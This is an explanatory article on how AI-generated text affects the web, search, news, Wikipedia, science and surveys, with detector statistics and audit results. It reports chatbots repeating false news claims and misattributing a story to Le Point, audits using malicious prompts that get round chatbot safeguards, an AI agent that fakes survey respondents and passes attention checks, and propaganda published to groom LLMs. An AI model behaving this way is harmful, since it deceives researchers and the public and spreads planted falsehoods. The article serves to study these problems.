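# AI pollution of the information ecosystem and the loss of consensus reality

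## What is information pollution by AI, and how much of the web is AI-generated?

Information pollution by AI happens when large amounts of machine-made text, images and video degrade the sources a society learns from. The phrase combines concerns about the information ecosystem (the people, institutions and technologies through which a society produces, finds and checks information) and consensus reality (the facts that people accept in common even when they disagree on other things). The argument is that as false or empty material fills the ecosystem, people lose the shared facts that voting, public debate and ordinary cooperation depend on.

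The phrase "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality" comes from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an MIT catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents into 24 subdomains. It is the title of subdomain 3.2, but the description there is much narrower. It covers "highly personalized AI-generated misinformation" that traps people in filter bubbles, where they see only what matches their existing beliefs, and so weakens shared reality and political life. Read literally, this leaves out most of what "pollution" suggests, such as bland machine-written filler that is the same for every visitor and may contain nothing false. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a broader problem, "epistemic erosion", in which AI systems can produce material much faster than fact-checkers, peer reviewers and credentialing bodies can handle it.

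In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate all 24 subdomains. The five that the experts judged most severe over the next five years included the neighbouring subdomain, false information, but not subdomain 3.2. However, the experts worked from the repository's definitions, so their ratings presumably apply to personalised misinformation and are less informative about the wider worry.

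That wider worry is older than ChatGPT. In a 2018 interview with BuzzFeed News, the technologist Aviv Ovadya warned of an "infocalypse" in which people would use cheap tools to forge audio, video and personal messages, platforms would reward whatever held attention, and convincing fakes would spread faster than anyone could check them. Reality apathy is the part of his argument that has lasted. It is the point at which people give up telling true from false because it takes too much effort. This can happen even if nobody believes a forgery, as long as checking becomes tedious and doesn't reliably settle what is true.

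*Tackling Threats to Informed Decision-Making in Democratic Societies* (Elizabeth Seger, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2020) treats the same problem as one of epistemic security, which is a society's ability to keep producing, sharing and acting on reliable information despite threats to that ability. On this view, the number of falsehoods in circulation matters less than the society's capacity to cope with them. A country could host many false web pages and still be secure if its people can find the true ones and know whom to trust in a crisis.

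Several steps lie between AI-written pages and the loss of a shared reality, and any of them could fail. AI text has to make up an appreciable share of what people publish. It has to reach the places where people look things up, such as search results, newspapers and encyclopedias, and make them worse. Chatbots that draw on the same web may then repeat the flawed material or filter it out. Finally, people's beliefs, or their trust, have to change as a result. Counting AI-written pages measures only the first step, but without a count we can only guess about the later ones.

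### How AI detectors work, and where they fail

Web pages rarely disclose what wrote them, so every count depends on AI detectors, programs that use statistical patterns to estimate whether a text came from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Some detectors, such as Pangram, a commercial product with a free open version, are classifiers trained on texts of known origin to recognize the word choices and sentence patterns that separate human from machine writing. Binoculars, a free alternative, needs no labelled examples. It runs a text through two LLMs and measures how improbable the wording is under one model, then divides by how improbable the other model's predictions are under that same model. Machine text tends to score low because an LLM mostly picks words that another LLM would also rate as likely.

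Detectors measure style, which is an imperfect clue to origin, and short texts contain too little of it to be classified reliably. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared four detectors. On texts of one to ten words, one of them, Binoculars, caught 61.6% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 35% of the human ones. Above 50 words, three of the four separated AI from human texts almost perfectly. Accuracy also varies with the model that wrote the text. In tests for Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), the detector Copyleaks missed 0.4% of articles by GPT-5 but 4.9% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, so detectors could miss an even larger share of articles by a model newer than any tested.

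Texts written partly by people and partly by AI are even harder to classify. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 258 texts that people had written with an LLM. Pangram's open version flagged 94% of them and Binoculars flagged 34%. The two programs separate "human" from "AI" at different points, so neither figure is simply right or wrong. In languages other than English, Pangram's open version caught only 36% of fully machine-written texts.

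Researchers can correct for such errors if they know how large they are. The pages a detector flags consist of the AI pages it catches plus the human pages it flags by mistake:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of a sample and catches 90% of AI text. If its false positive rate, the share of human text it wrongly flags, is 1%, the true share of AI text is 9/89, or about 10%. If the rate is 5%, the true share is 5/85, or about 6%. This increase of four percentage points lowers the estimate by about two fifths because human pages so outnumber AI pages that even a low error rate produces many wrong flags.

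The same arithmetic shows why a detector's score is weak evidence against an individual author. At the 1% rate, about 9 of every 100 flagged pages are human work; at 5%, about 47 are. A researcher can subtract those pages from a total without knowing which ones they are, but that correction can't show whether a particular writer used AI. In October 2026, days after giving out its award, the Caine Prize for African Writing put the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the case was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described it.

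Detectors' error rates in laboratory tests also do not reliably predict their error rates on the web. Visokay and colleagues set the open version of Pangram to wrongly flag 1% of human-written test texts as AI-generated. When they ran it on web pages from before 2022, when almost nothing online came from an LLM, it flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector more than the prose did.

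### Four counts of the web

Three of the four main estimates use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI companies also use to train their models. For the Pew Research Center report *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the archive. Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages, and Graphite, a marketing firm, sampled 55,400 articles. Dolezal and colleagues used the Internet Archive instead, examining pages from the month they first appeared there.

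| Study | What it counts | What qualifies as AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues (Pew) | All English pages, old and new, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by AI | 10% |
| Same study | Only pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Same | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | AI-generated or AI-edited | About 24% (11.6% on the most central sites, 27.5% on the least) |
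| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, by mid-2025 | AI-generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and listicles, early 2026 | Mostly AI-generated | About 50% |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the age of the pages they count. Pew's 10% includes every old page still online, and a page from 2015 cannot have come from ChatGPT. Restricting the sample to later pages more than triples the figure. However, Pew Research Center explains in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code and that these are not a random subset, so the higher figure may not represent all recent pages. It is close to Dolezal and colleagues' 35%, but the two figures cover different periods. Pew's pools more than three years of pages, and AI text was still spreading for most of that time, whereas theirs describes what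 was new in the first half of 2025.

Graphite got a higher figure because it counted only articles. It left out forums, home pages and category pages, which Search Engine Journal, in comparing the studies, points out are not where people turn to AI for help. Graphite also required a kind of markup that publishers add largely so that search engines can read their pages, which probably tilts the sample towards commercial sites. According to Binghamton University, the AI-written articles in Graphite's earlier study, from 2025, were mostly news updates, how-to guides, lifestyle posts, reviews and product explainers. AI could therefore have written half of new articles but a much smaller share of everything online.

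The gap between Pew's estimate and that of Visokay and colleagues is harder to explain. Both teams used the same open version of Pangram on the same archive, a month apart, but Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages is 32.8%, more than three times Pew's. Two reasons are that they dropped pages with little text, which removed about two fifths of all captures, and that they corrected for AI pages the detector misses, which Pew did not. With the 72% detection rate they measured on one English test set and Pew's false positive rate of about 1%, their correction would raise Pew's 10% to nearly 13%.

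Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures if menus and other clutter were not removed. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% is below the range. Pew's stricter cut-off may explain some of the remaining gap. Pew chose it to match Pangram's more accurate commercial version, and flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English pages in the other study.

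The real uncertainty in the 24% estimate is wider than the published margin of 22.9% to 24.4%. There is no large body of web pages from after 2022 known to be human-written, so the data alone cannot show whether a rise in flags comes from more AI text or from more human text being wrongly flagged. The main model allows the detectors' error rates to change once, at the start of the chatbot era. If the rates are held constant, the estimate rises to 27.7%, but that version fits the data much worse. In a small pilot that allowed the false positive rate to change from month to month, estimates ranged from 9% to 22%.

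A second detector, Binoculars, flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Pangram flagged, far below its catch rate on test sets, so the estimate rests almost wholly on Pangram. Pew also relied on Pangram, as did Dolezal and colleagues. Graphite came closest to an independent check, because it averaged Pangram's results with those of two detectors from other companies, and all three showed a similar trend.

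The evidence for how AI text varies across sites is stronger than the evidence for its overall level. Both Common Crawl studies of whole pages find the most AI text on .com addresses, less on .org, and the least on .edu and .gov. Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. The top tier holds roughly 900 sites, including Wikimedia, the Internet Archive and the European Union, while the lowest-ranked sites include small businesses and personal pages. The two least-linked tiers account for about four fifths of the growth in AI text since the end of 2021. If links indicate where readers go, the average reader sees less AI text than the average page contains. Even in the top tier, though, the AI share is 11.6%, up from close to zero five years ago.

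The studies also seem to disagree about whether the spread has slowed. Graphite's share reached 48% two years after ChatGPT's release and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Over the same period, Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages rose faster than before, by 8.1 percentage points a year against 4.6 in the previous two years. Some rise is expected, because a web that is one quarter AI text will keep moving towards one half if half of new text is AI-generated. But the rise should slow as the share nears one half, and so far it has sped up. Perhaps people are publishing more pages in total, site owners are rewriting old ones with AI, or product and service pages are catching up with articles, but no count yet separates these explanations.

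The best-known forecast is that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, which Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) attributes to a 2022 Europol report. All four figures are well below that. The highest is about half, and it applies only to new articles. However, the forecast covered all kinds of content, and these studies count only text on pages that a crawler can reach, so they don't test the forecast for images or video.

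### Has the web's text become worse?

A large share of AI text would matter less if the text were as good as what it replaced. Dolezal and colleagues were the first to test this on something close to the whole web. They measured six properties of the pages in 33 monthly samples from August 2022 to May 2025, and checked whether any of them varied with that month's share of AI text.

Pages grew more alike in meaning (a correlation of 0.47), and more of them had a positive tone (0.56). In a direct comparison, AI pages were also 33% more similar to one another than human pages were, and their average score for positive sentiment was about double. But on a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, the averages were only 0.07 for AI pages and 0.05 for the rest, so two random AI pages still have very little in common.

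The other four tests found no significant link between AI text and factual errors (−0.19), fewer citations of outside sources, more padding, or convergence on a single style. In the team's survey of US adults, however, a majority agreed with all six complaints, and 83% said that individual writing styles were disappearing. About three quarters said they were running into more false information, but the published shares for that question add up to 110%, so at least one of them is a misprint.

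With so few monthly points, only a correlation beyond about 0.34 in either direction would count as significant, so the analysis could easily miss a modest real effect. The test of factual accuracy rests on less evidence than the others. An LLM extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people recruited online each checked the claims from five articles. That covers at most 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month. The checkers spent 41 minutes on average, which is under two minutes per claim for a full set of 25. They could also answer that there was not enough evidence, and those claims did not count as errors. Invented details about an obscure product or a small town would often fall into that category. The test did not cover opinions, vague statements or misleading omissions.

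The result therefore suggests that AI had not filled the web with plain, checkable falsehoods by mid-2025, but it is not evidence that AI pages are as reliable as human ones. Dolezal and colleagues suspect that the more immediate danger is a loss of trust, because readers who cannot tell what a machine wrote may start to discount everything. That would be another cause of what Ovadya calls reality apathy.

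### The dead internet theory and bot traffic

The dead internet theory is the claim that bots already account for most online activity. It circulated on forums before ChatGPT existed, and its conspiratorial form includes the claim that governments and corporations run the bots to manipulate the public. People now use the name more loosely for the feeling that the web has filled up with machine-made material.

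Those who take the theory seriously often cite figures for automated traffic. The security company Imperva estimated in its *2025 Bad Bot Report* that bots made up 51% of web traffic in 2024. Cloudflare reported about 31% in 2024. Both companies count requests to their own customers' sites, and both sell protection against bots, so they benefit if the figures cause alarm. The 20-point difference between them is reason enough not to treat either figure as a measurement of the whole internet.

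Even an exact figure for bot traffic would not measure how much of the web's text is AI-generated. A bot visit is an automated request for a page, and may come from a search engine's crawler, a price checker or a program that tests whether a site is up. A crawler that fetches ten thousand human-written pages adds ten thousand bot visits but no text, and an AI-written review that only people read adds no bot visits. The theory is most plausible on social media, where fake accounts can post and reply to one another. The page counts can't be used to test it there, because Common Crawl does not collect content behind logins or inside apps, and a typical post is too short for a detector to classify.

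## What has AI done to search, news and shared stores of knowledge?

Cheap AI-written articles can fill search results and make good pages harder to find. AI summaries can answer a question using a publisher's work, so that the reader doesn't visit the publisher's site and the publisher loses the income from that visit. People who get their answers from a chatbot may stop writing the forum posts and encyclopedia articles that others relied on. The lost income and contributions would be a problem even if every AI answer were correct.

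### Content farms

An AI content farm is a website that publishes AI-generated articles in bulk, with little human oversight, to earn advertising money or spread propaganda. Content farms existed before LLMs, but their owners had to pay writers. Many make their money from automated advertising, in which software sells the ad space on a page as it loads, usually regardless of the page's content. If a site earns $2 per thousand visits, an article that a freelancer wrote for $100 needs 50,000 visits to break even, while one that an LLM wrote for a cent needs five. The owner can therefore profit from publishing thousands of articles even if each one gets few readers.

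The best-known count comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In April 2023 its analysts found 49 sites that seemed to be mostly or entirely AI-generated. They searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. By March 2026 the total had reached 3,006, and NewsGuard (2026) put the growth at 300 to 500 sites a month. Pangram's detector now finds candidates, and analysts remove the false positives. NewsGuard (2026) counts a site if much of its content comes from AI, it doesn't clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that humans wrote it. NewsGuard's public tracker, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), also requires strong evidence that nobody is properly checking the output. Both sources give the same total, so it is unclear which definition the count follows.

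The change of method also makes the growth hard to interpret. NewsGuard says the total more than doubled in a year, which probably means an average of well under 200 new sites a month. Some of the jump to 300 or more a month may therefore come from faster detection. The total is surely too low, though. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports more than 15,000 in French alone, while NewsGuard's list spans 16 languages. NewsGuard also sells its data to advertisers who want to avoid such sites, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. Its individual cases are easier to check than its total. In October 2025, a site called "News 24" reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the halftime performer. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl, but ads from Expedia, AT&T and other large brands ran beside the story.

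A list of known farms can't show how often people come across one. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) gets closer to measuring this by classifying whole websites, because a detector's mistakes on single pages tend to average out over many. The researchers took 15 pages from each site, removed menus and repeated text, ran the detector Binoculars on the rest and trained a simple classifier on the spread of scores. On test sites of known origin, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human-written ones and missed about 2% of the AI-generated ones. It nearly always classified sites with LLM-polished human drafts as human-written.

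The team estimates that 20.9% of sites in Common Crawl in early 2026 consisted mostly of AI-generated text. This seems to cover only the 2,839 new sites, those whose oldest sampled page dates from that period. Among all 117,069 sites sampled from 2020 onwards, the share was 7.3%. The share for new sites was 25% in the first half of 2025, but the fall since then may not be real, because the team's classifier missed all 67 test sites that the researchers built in September 2026 with the latest version of a commercial AI site builder. The detector Pangram caught all 67, but using it throughout would have cost over 300 times as much.

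The team also submitted 10,000 how-to questions, taken from wikiHow titles, to Bing in 2025. Of the 18,169 sites with enough text to classify, 13.6% were mostly AI-generated, and 63.5% of the searches had at least one such site in the top 20 results. The second figure is high partly because each search had 20 results. Each mostly AI-generated site appeared about six times on average, so these sites made up roughly 15,000 of the 200,000 results, or 7% to 8%. The real share could be higher, because more than two thirds of the sites Bing returned had too few usable pages to classify. Bing ranked the AI sites only slightly lower than the rest (a median position of 12, against 11). AI articles are especially common among how-to guides, and the researchers did not test Google or check whether the advice was correct.

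About two thirds of the AI-dominated sites in Bing's results had addresses that were in use before 2023, and a third of those addresses had been empty or dormant until someone revived them. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later carried generic posts on topics from weather to tattoos. Some buyers acquire working newsrooms instead. Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, describe how Brown Brothers Media turned struggling news sites into AI content mills, then halted publication after their investigation. He and Govindan traced 18 of the AI-dominated sites to a single advertising account. Together these sites held over 290,000 posts, and each credited all of its articles to one invented author.

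Paying for volume has had similar effects on Facebook and Amazon. In *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024), DiResta and Goldstein examined more than 100 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. One such image drew about 40 million views and was among the 20 most-viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023. Some of the pages sent their audience to ad-filled websites, and others sold products that didn't exist. People now call this AI slop, meaning low-quality AI material made in bulk to attract attention. On Amazon, self-published authors can earn money for each page that subscribers read, which rewards anyone who can produce many titles cheaply. In September 2023 Amazon limited these authors to three new titles a day. Nobody has a reliable count of the AI-written books on Amazon, and readers see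 no label identifying them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that readers can therefore suspect any title, including one that a person wrote.

### AI Overviews and the income of publishers

For two decades publishers let Google index their pages, and in return Google sent them readers, who saw advertisements or subscribed. AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google shows with its search results, weaken that trade. Google draws on publishers' pages to write them, but readers satisfied with a summary don't visit those pages, and the publishers still have to pay for the reporting or product tests.

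*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) tested this with a randomised experiment on 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the United States. A browser extension recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 of them, it also removed every AI Overview and closed the gap, while 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of the people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The remaining participants got AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but so many dropped out or bypassed it that the researchers treat those results as exploratory.

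*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) compared people who saw the overviews with people for whom they were hidden. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.37 times per search, against 0.62 times for those who didn't. The revised version of the paper puts this fall at 39.8%, and the April draft put it at 38%. Hiding the overviews therefore raised clicks by about two thirds. Reports of a 39.8% rise are wrong because that percentage is measured from the number of clicks without overviews. The share of searches that ended without a click to an outside site was 73% with the overviews and 54% without them, a relative increase of 34.5%. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups behaved alike.

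Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches, so the loss over all searches was roughly one sixth of clicks. The participants got no measurable benefit in exchange, as both groups rated Google about the same for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside the overviews supplied only about 8% of clicks, so they did little to make up the loss. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, reports on a second randomised experiment, with 1,100 people, in which removing Google's AI features raised the click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to an outside site, by 8.8 percentage points.

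Publishers' own figures often show larger falls but are weaker evidence of the cause. Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* covers 19 media companies whose visits from Google fell by a median of 10% in a year; the 25% in the headline is the upper end of the range for most of them. Southern (2026), in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*, reports a much larger fall at one big publisher. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK's competition regulator that click-through rates had dropped by as much as 89%, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, but that figure is the worst case. Publishers can also lose visits because Google changes its rankings, a rival does better or readers move to chatbots and video. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing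 the Web Toward Zero Clicks* links Business Insider's staff cuts of 21% to a 55% fall in its search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, but Google didn't launch AI Overviews in the United States until May 2024, two years into that period.

Google replies that outside studies wrongly suggest dramatic falls in total traffic, and that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. The experiment counts against the claim about quality. PPC Land reports that people stayed on the sites they visited for about as long, and turned back about as often, whether or not they had seen overviews. The claim about total traffic is harder to judge. Participants who saw overviews did not search more, but two weeks is too short to show whether AI makes people use Google more over several years. Google says its AI features send billions of clicks a week to websites, but *Google Puts A Number On AI Search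 Clicks, Without The Data* (Southern, 2026) notes that outsiders cannot check this number. In December 2026 Google began showing site owners how many clicks they get from those features. *Google has revealed its AI click data* (Wilson-Beales, 2026) points out that the new reports can't show how many visits AI has displaced.

### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Wikipedia carries no advertising, so losing a visit doesn't directly cost it money, but its future editors and donors come from its readers. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared about half a million English articles with their German and French versions, before and after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States. Neither Germany nor France had AI Overviews by default during the study period, which ended in December 2024, so those versions show roughly how traffic would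 have changed without them. Search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month.

The fall was probably larger among readers who saw the summaries, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the entire loss was among American readers, it would amount to 12% to 14% of their search visits. Unlike the click experiment, this design would be distorted by anything else that affected only English readers in 2024. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google also disputes the use of referrals as the measure. Evidence that AI has reduced editing on Wikipedia is weaker than the evidence on readership.

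AI also supplies some of Wikipedia's new articles. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) used two detectors, set to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, to check English articles that people had created in August 2024. The detectors flagged over 5%, which leaves at least 4% after allowing for false positives. Many of the flagged articles promoted a business or a person, or pushed one side of a dispute, and they tended to have fewer references and links. Unlike a search engine's users, Wikipedia's volunteers can remove such articles. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete an obviously unreviewed AI article without the usual week of discussion. Typical signs are a leftover chatbot reply or references to works that don't exist.

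The clearest loss of human contributions is at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then little help. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to those sites. The remaining posts did not receive better votes, as they should have if chatbots had replaced only beginners' repetitive questions. Experienced users also posted less.

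By December 2025, Stack Overflow was getting fewer than 4,000 new questions a month, according to its public database, down from about 200,000 at its peak in 2014. AI does not account for all of the decline, which began years before ChatGPT. Individual programmers may well be better off with chatbots, which answer instantly and spare them criticism from moderators. But a chatbot's answer usually helps one person and then disappears from view, while answers on Stack Overflow stay available for everyone to read and correct. AI companies also lose a source of training data.

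Burtch, Lee and Chen found in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (2024) that programming forums on Reddit did not decline the way Stack Overflow did, possibly because people also go there for company. AI search may even have helped Reddit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2026 study in which comments and the number of commenters rose after exposure to AI Overviews, which link to Reddit unusually often.

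### Scientific papers and peer review

In science, AI's main effect so far is on volume. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), by Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words, such as "delves", that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. It estimates that authors used an LLM on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The estimate includes both AI-edited and AI-generated text, and does not measure whether the research was sound.

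Much of that use is probably helpful. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers who took up LLMs went on to post about a third more papers on arXiv, the main server for unreviewed papers in physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50% more on two other servers. The gains were largest for authors who were probably not native English speakers, and who had been at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to their science. But the study also found that sophisticated prose, which used to go with a better chance of publication, went with a worse one in LLM-assisted papers. Editors and reviewers have lost a rough but quick way of deciding which papers deserve a close reading, just as they have more to read.

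In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. The cap applies equally to prolific researchers and paper mills, and a large group can still submit many papers by spreading them among its members.

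Peer reviewers use LLMs too. Liang, Izzo and colleagues, in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), estimated that LLMs had written or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for four AI conferences. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline. Pangram classed about 21% of reviews for a 2026 conference as fully AI-generated, though it sells the detector it used.

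The result can be different when the AI comments on the reviewer's work instead of replacing it. *Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial covering more than 20,000 reviews. An LLM pointed out vague or mistaken comments to some reviewers, who then decided whether to revise them. Of those who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, and assessors who did not know which version was which found the revised ones more informative.

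### Online surveys

Researchers, governments and journalists use surveys to learn what a population thinks, and most surveys now recruit people online for small payments. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Westwood built an AI agent that answers questionnaires as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to reverse the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election. So few responses would have been enough because the polls were close.

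Westwood showed what such an agent can do but did not measure how many are answering real surveys. There is better evidence that people use AI to help them answer. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports that 34% of participants on a popular recruitment platform said they had used an LLM to help with questions that call for a written answer. LLM answers were also more alike and more positive than human ones, especially in descriptions of social groups. Such answers would make a population look more positive and more united than it is, which could mislead researchers studying whether people still agree on the facts.

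## Do AI systems repeat and amplify the flawed material they take in?

Web pages can affect a chatbot's answers through training or retrieval. In training, a company adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts a huge body of text well, and the effects last until further training changes them. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web when someone asks a question, and the pages it finds become part of the model's input. A company can block a bad site from retrieval, but undoing the site's influence on the weights is much harder. Outsiders rarely know what text a commercial model was trained on. Most accuracy tests cover only the finished answer, so they can't be used to determine whether an error came from training or retrieval.

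### Accuracy on the news

One of the largest tests is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union ran with the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and rated over 3,000 answers. The best-known result is that 45% of the 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions had at least one significant issue.

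The 45% includes answers with problems other than accuracy; only 20% had a significant accuracy problem. Poor sourcing was more common, at 31%, including answers that cited no source or one that didn't support the claim. Gemini raised the total considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three chatbots. The journalists also asked each chatbot to use their own broadcaster's reporting where possible, which created another opportunity for sourcing errors. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant issues fell to 37%, from 51% in an earlier test it had run itself.

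NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Part of the increase came from the chatbots answering more often, since they declined 31% of the time in 2024 and never in 2025. The share of responses that NewsGuard counted as debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose from about 26% to 35%, which is well short of doubling, and the questions they used to decline may have been harder. NewsGuard attributes the worse results to web search, which the chatbots had begun to use, because they treated unreliable sites as credible.

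The results of these audits also vary a lot from month to month. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, the failure rate, which includes declining to answer, was 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July. Each audit uses only ten false claims, so one or two difficult ones can change the rate. In January 2026 it was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

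*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a more recent test with better results, which NPR, the American public radio network, ran with NewsGuard in July 2026. The researchers chose 15 falsehoods that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each falsehood, they wrote one neutral question and one that assumed it was true, then put all 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

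NPR also ran the questions through four search engines, and the chatbots failed less often than the search engines did. For this comparison, a search failed only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically, and a chatbot failed only if it did not challenge the falsehood at all. The chatbots' advantage on questions like these is probably real, because the standard is generous to search. A page with one good link passes even if the reader opens a bad one.

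The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots and failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the falsehoods they addressed, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of theirs, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. These failures may matter more than a chatbot's because people see the summaries without asking for them and, as the click experiments found, often don't click any of the links.

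### Why the audits disagree

The failure rate depends heavily on how researchers phrase their questions. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard's regular audits test each false claim in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumes the claim is true, and with a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The NPR test had no malicious prompts. A propagandist who wants help writing an article might use one, but a reader who wants to know what happened wouldn't, so a rate that averages all three doesn't reflect well what either would encounter.

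Researchers must also decide how to count half-right answers. Asked about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and said only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count such answers as debunks. Google objected that many "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were rare. NewsGuard's regular audits and the EBU study also lack a baseline, so a 35% error rate can't show whether a search engine would have informed people better.

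Chatbots make different mistakes on more ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and rated their answers to 22 of them. None repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions, but they did present outdated figures as current and apply rules from one part of the United Kingdom to all of it. When Full Fact (2026) asked about fake content and false claims then circulating online, however, several models repeated misinformation, in some cases after the charity had published its fact checks.

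### LLM grooming and data voids

LLM grooming means publishing propaganda in bulk so that AI systems will learn or retrieve it. The main suspect is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin web domains with some 3.6 million articles. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33.5% of cases, debunked them in 48.2% and given inconclusive answers in the rest (The Decoder, *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*).

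Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure a month later. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported the false claim. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers (8%). In four of those, they used the site to support a falsehood, and in about ten they presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". In most of the others, they warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation campaign.

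Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full questions or coding rules, for choosing obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for counting claims that chatbots repeated together with claims that they flagged as disinformation. The published breakdown does have a separate category for debunks, but the last criticism is hard to assess without the coding rules.

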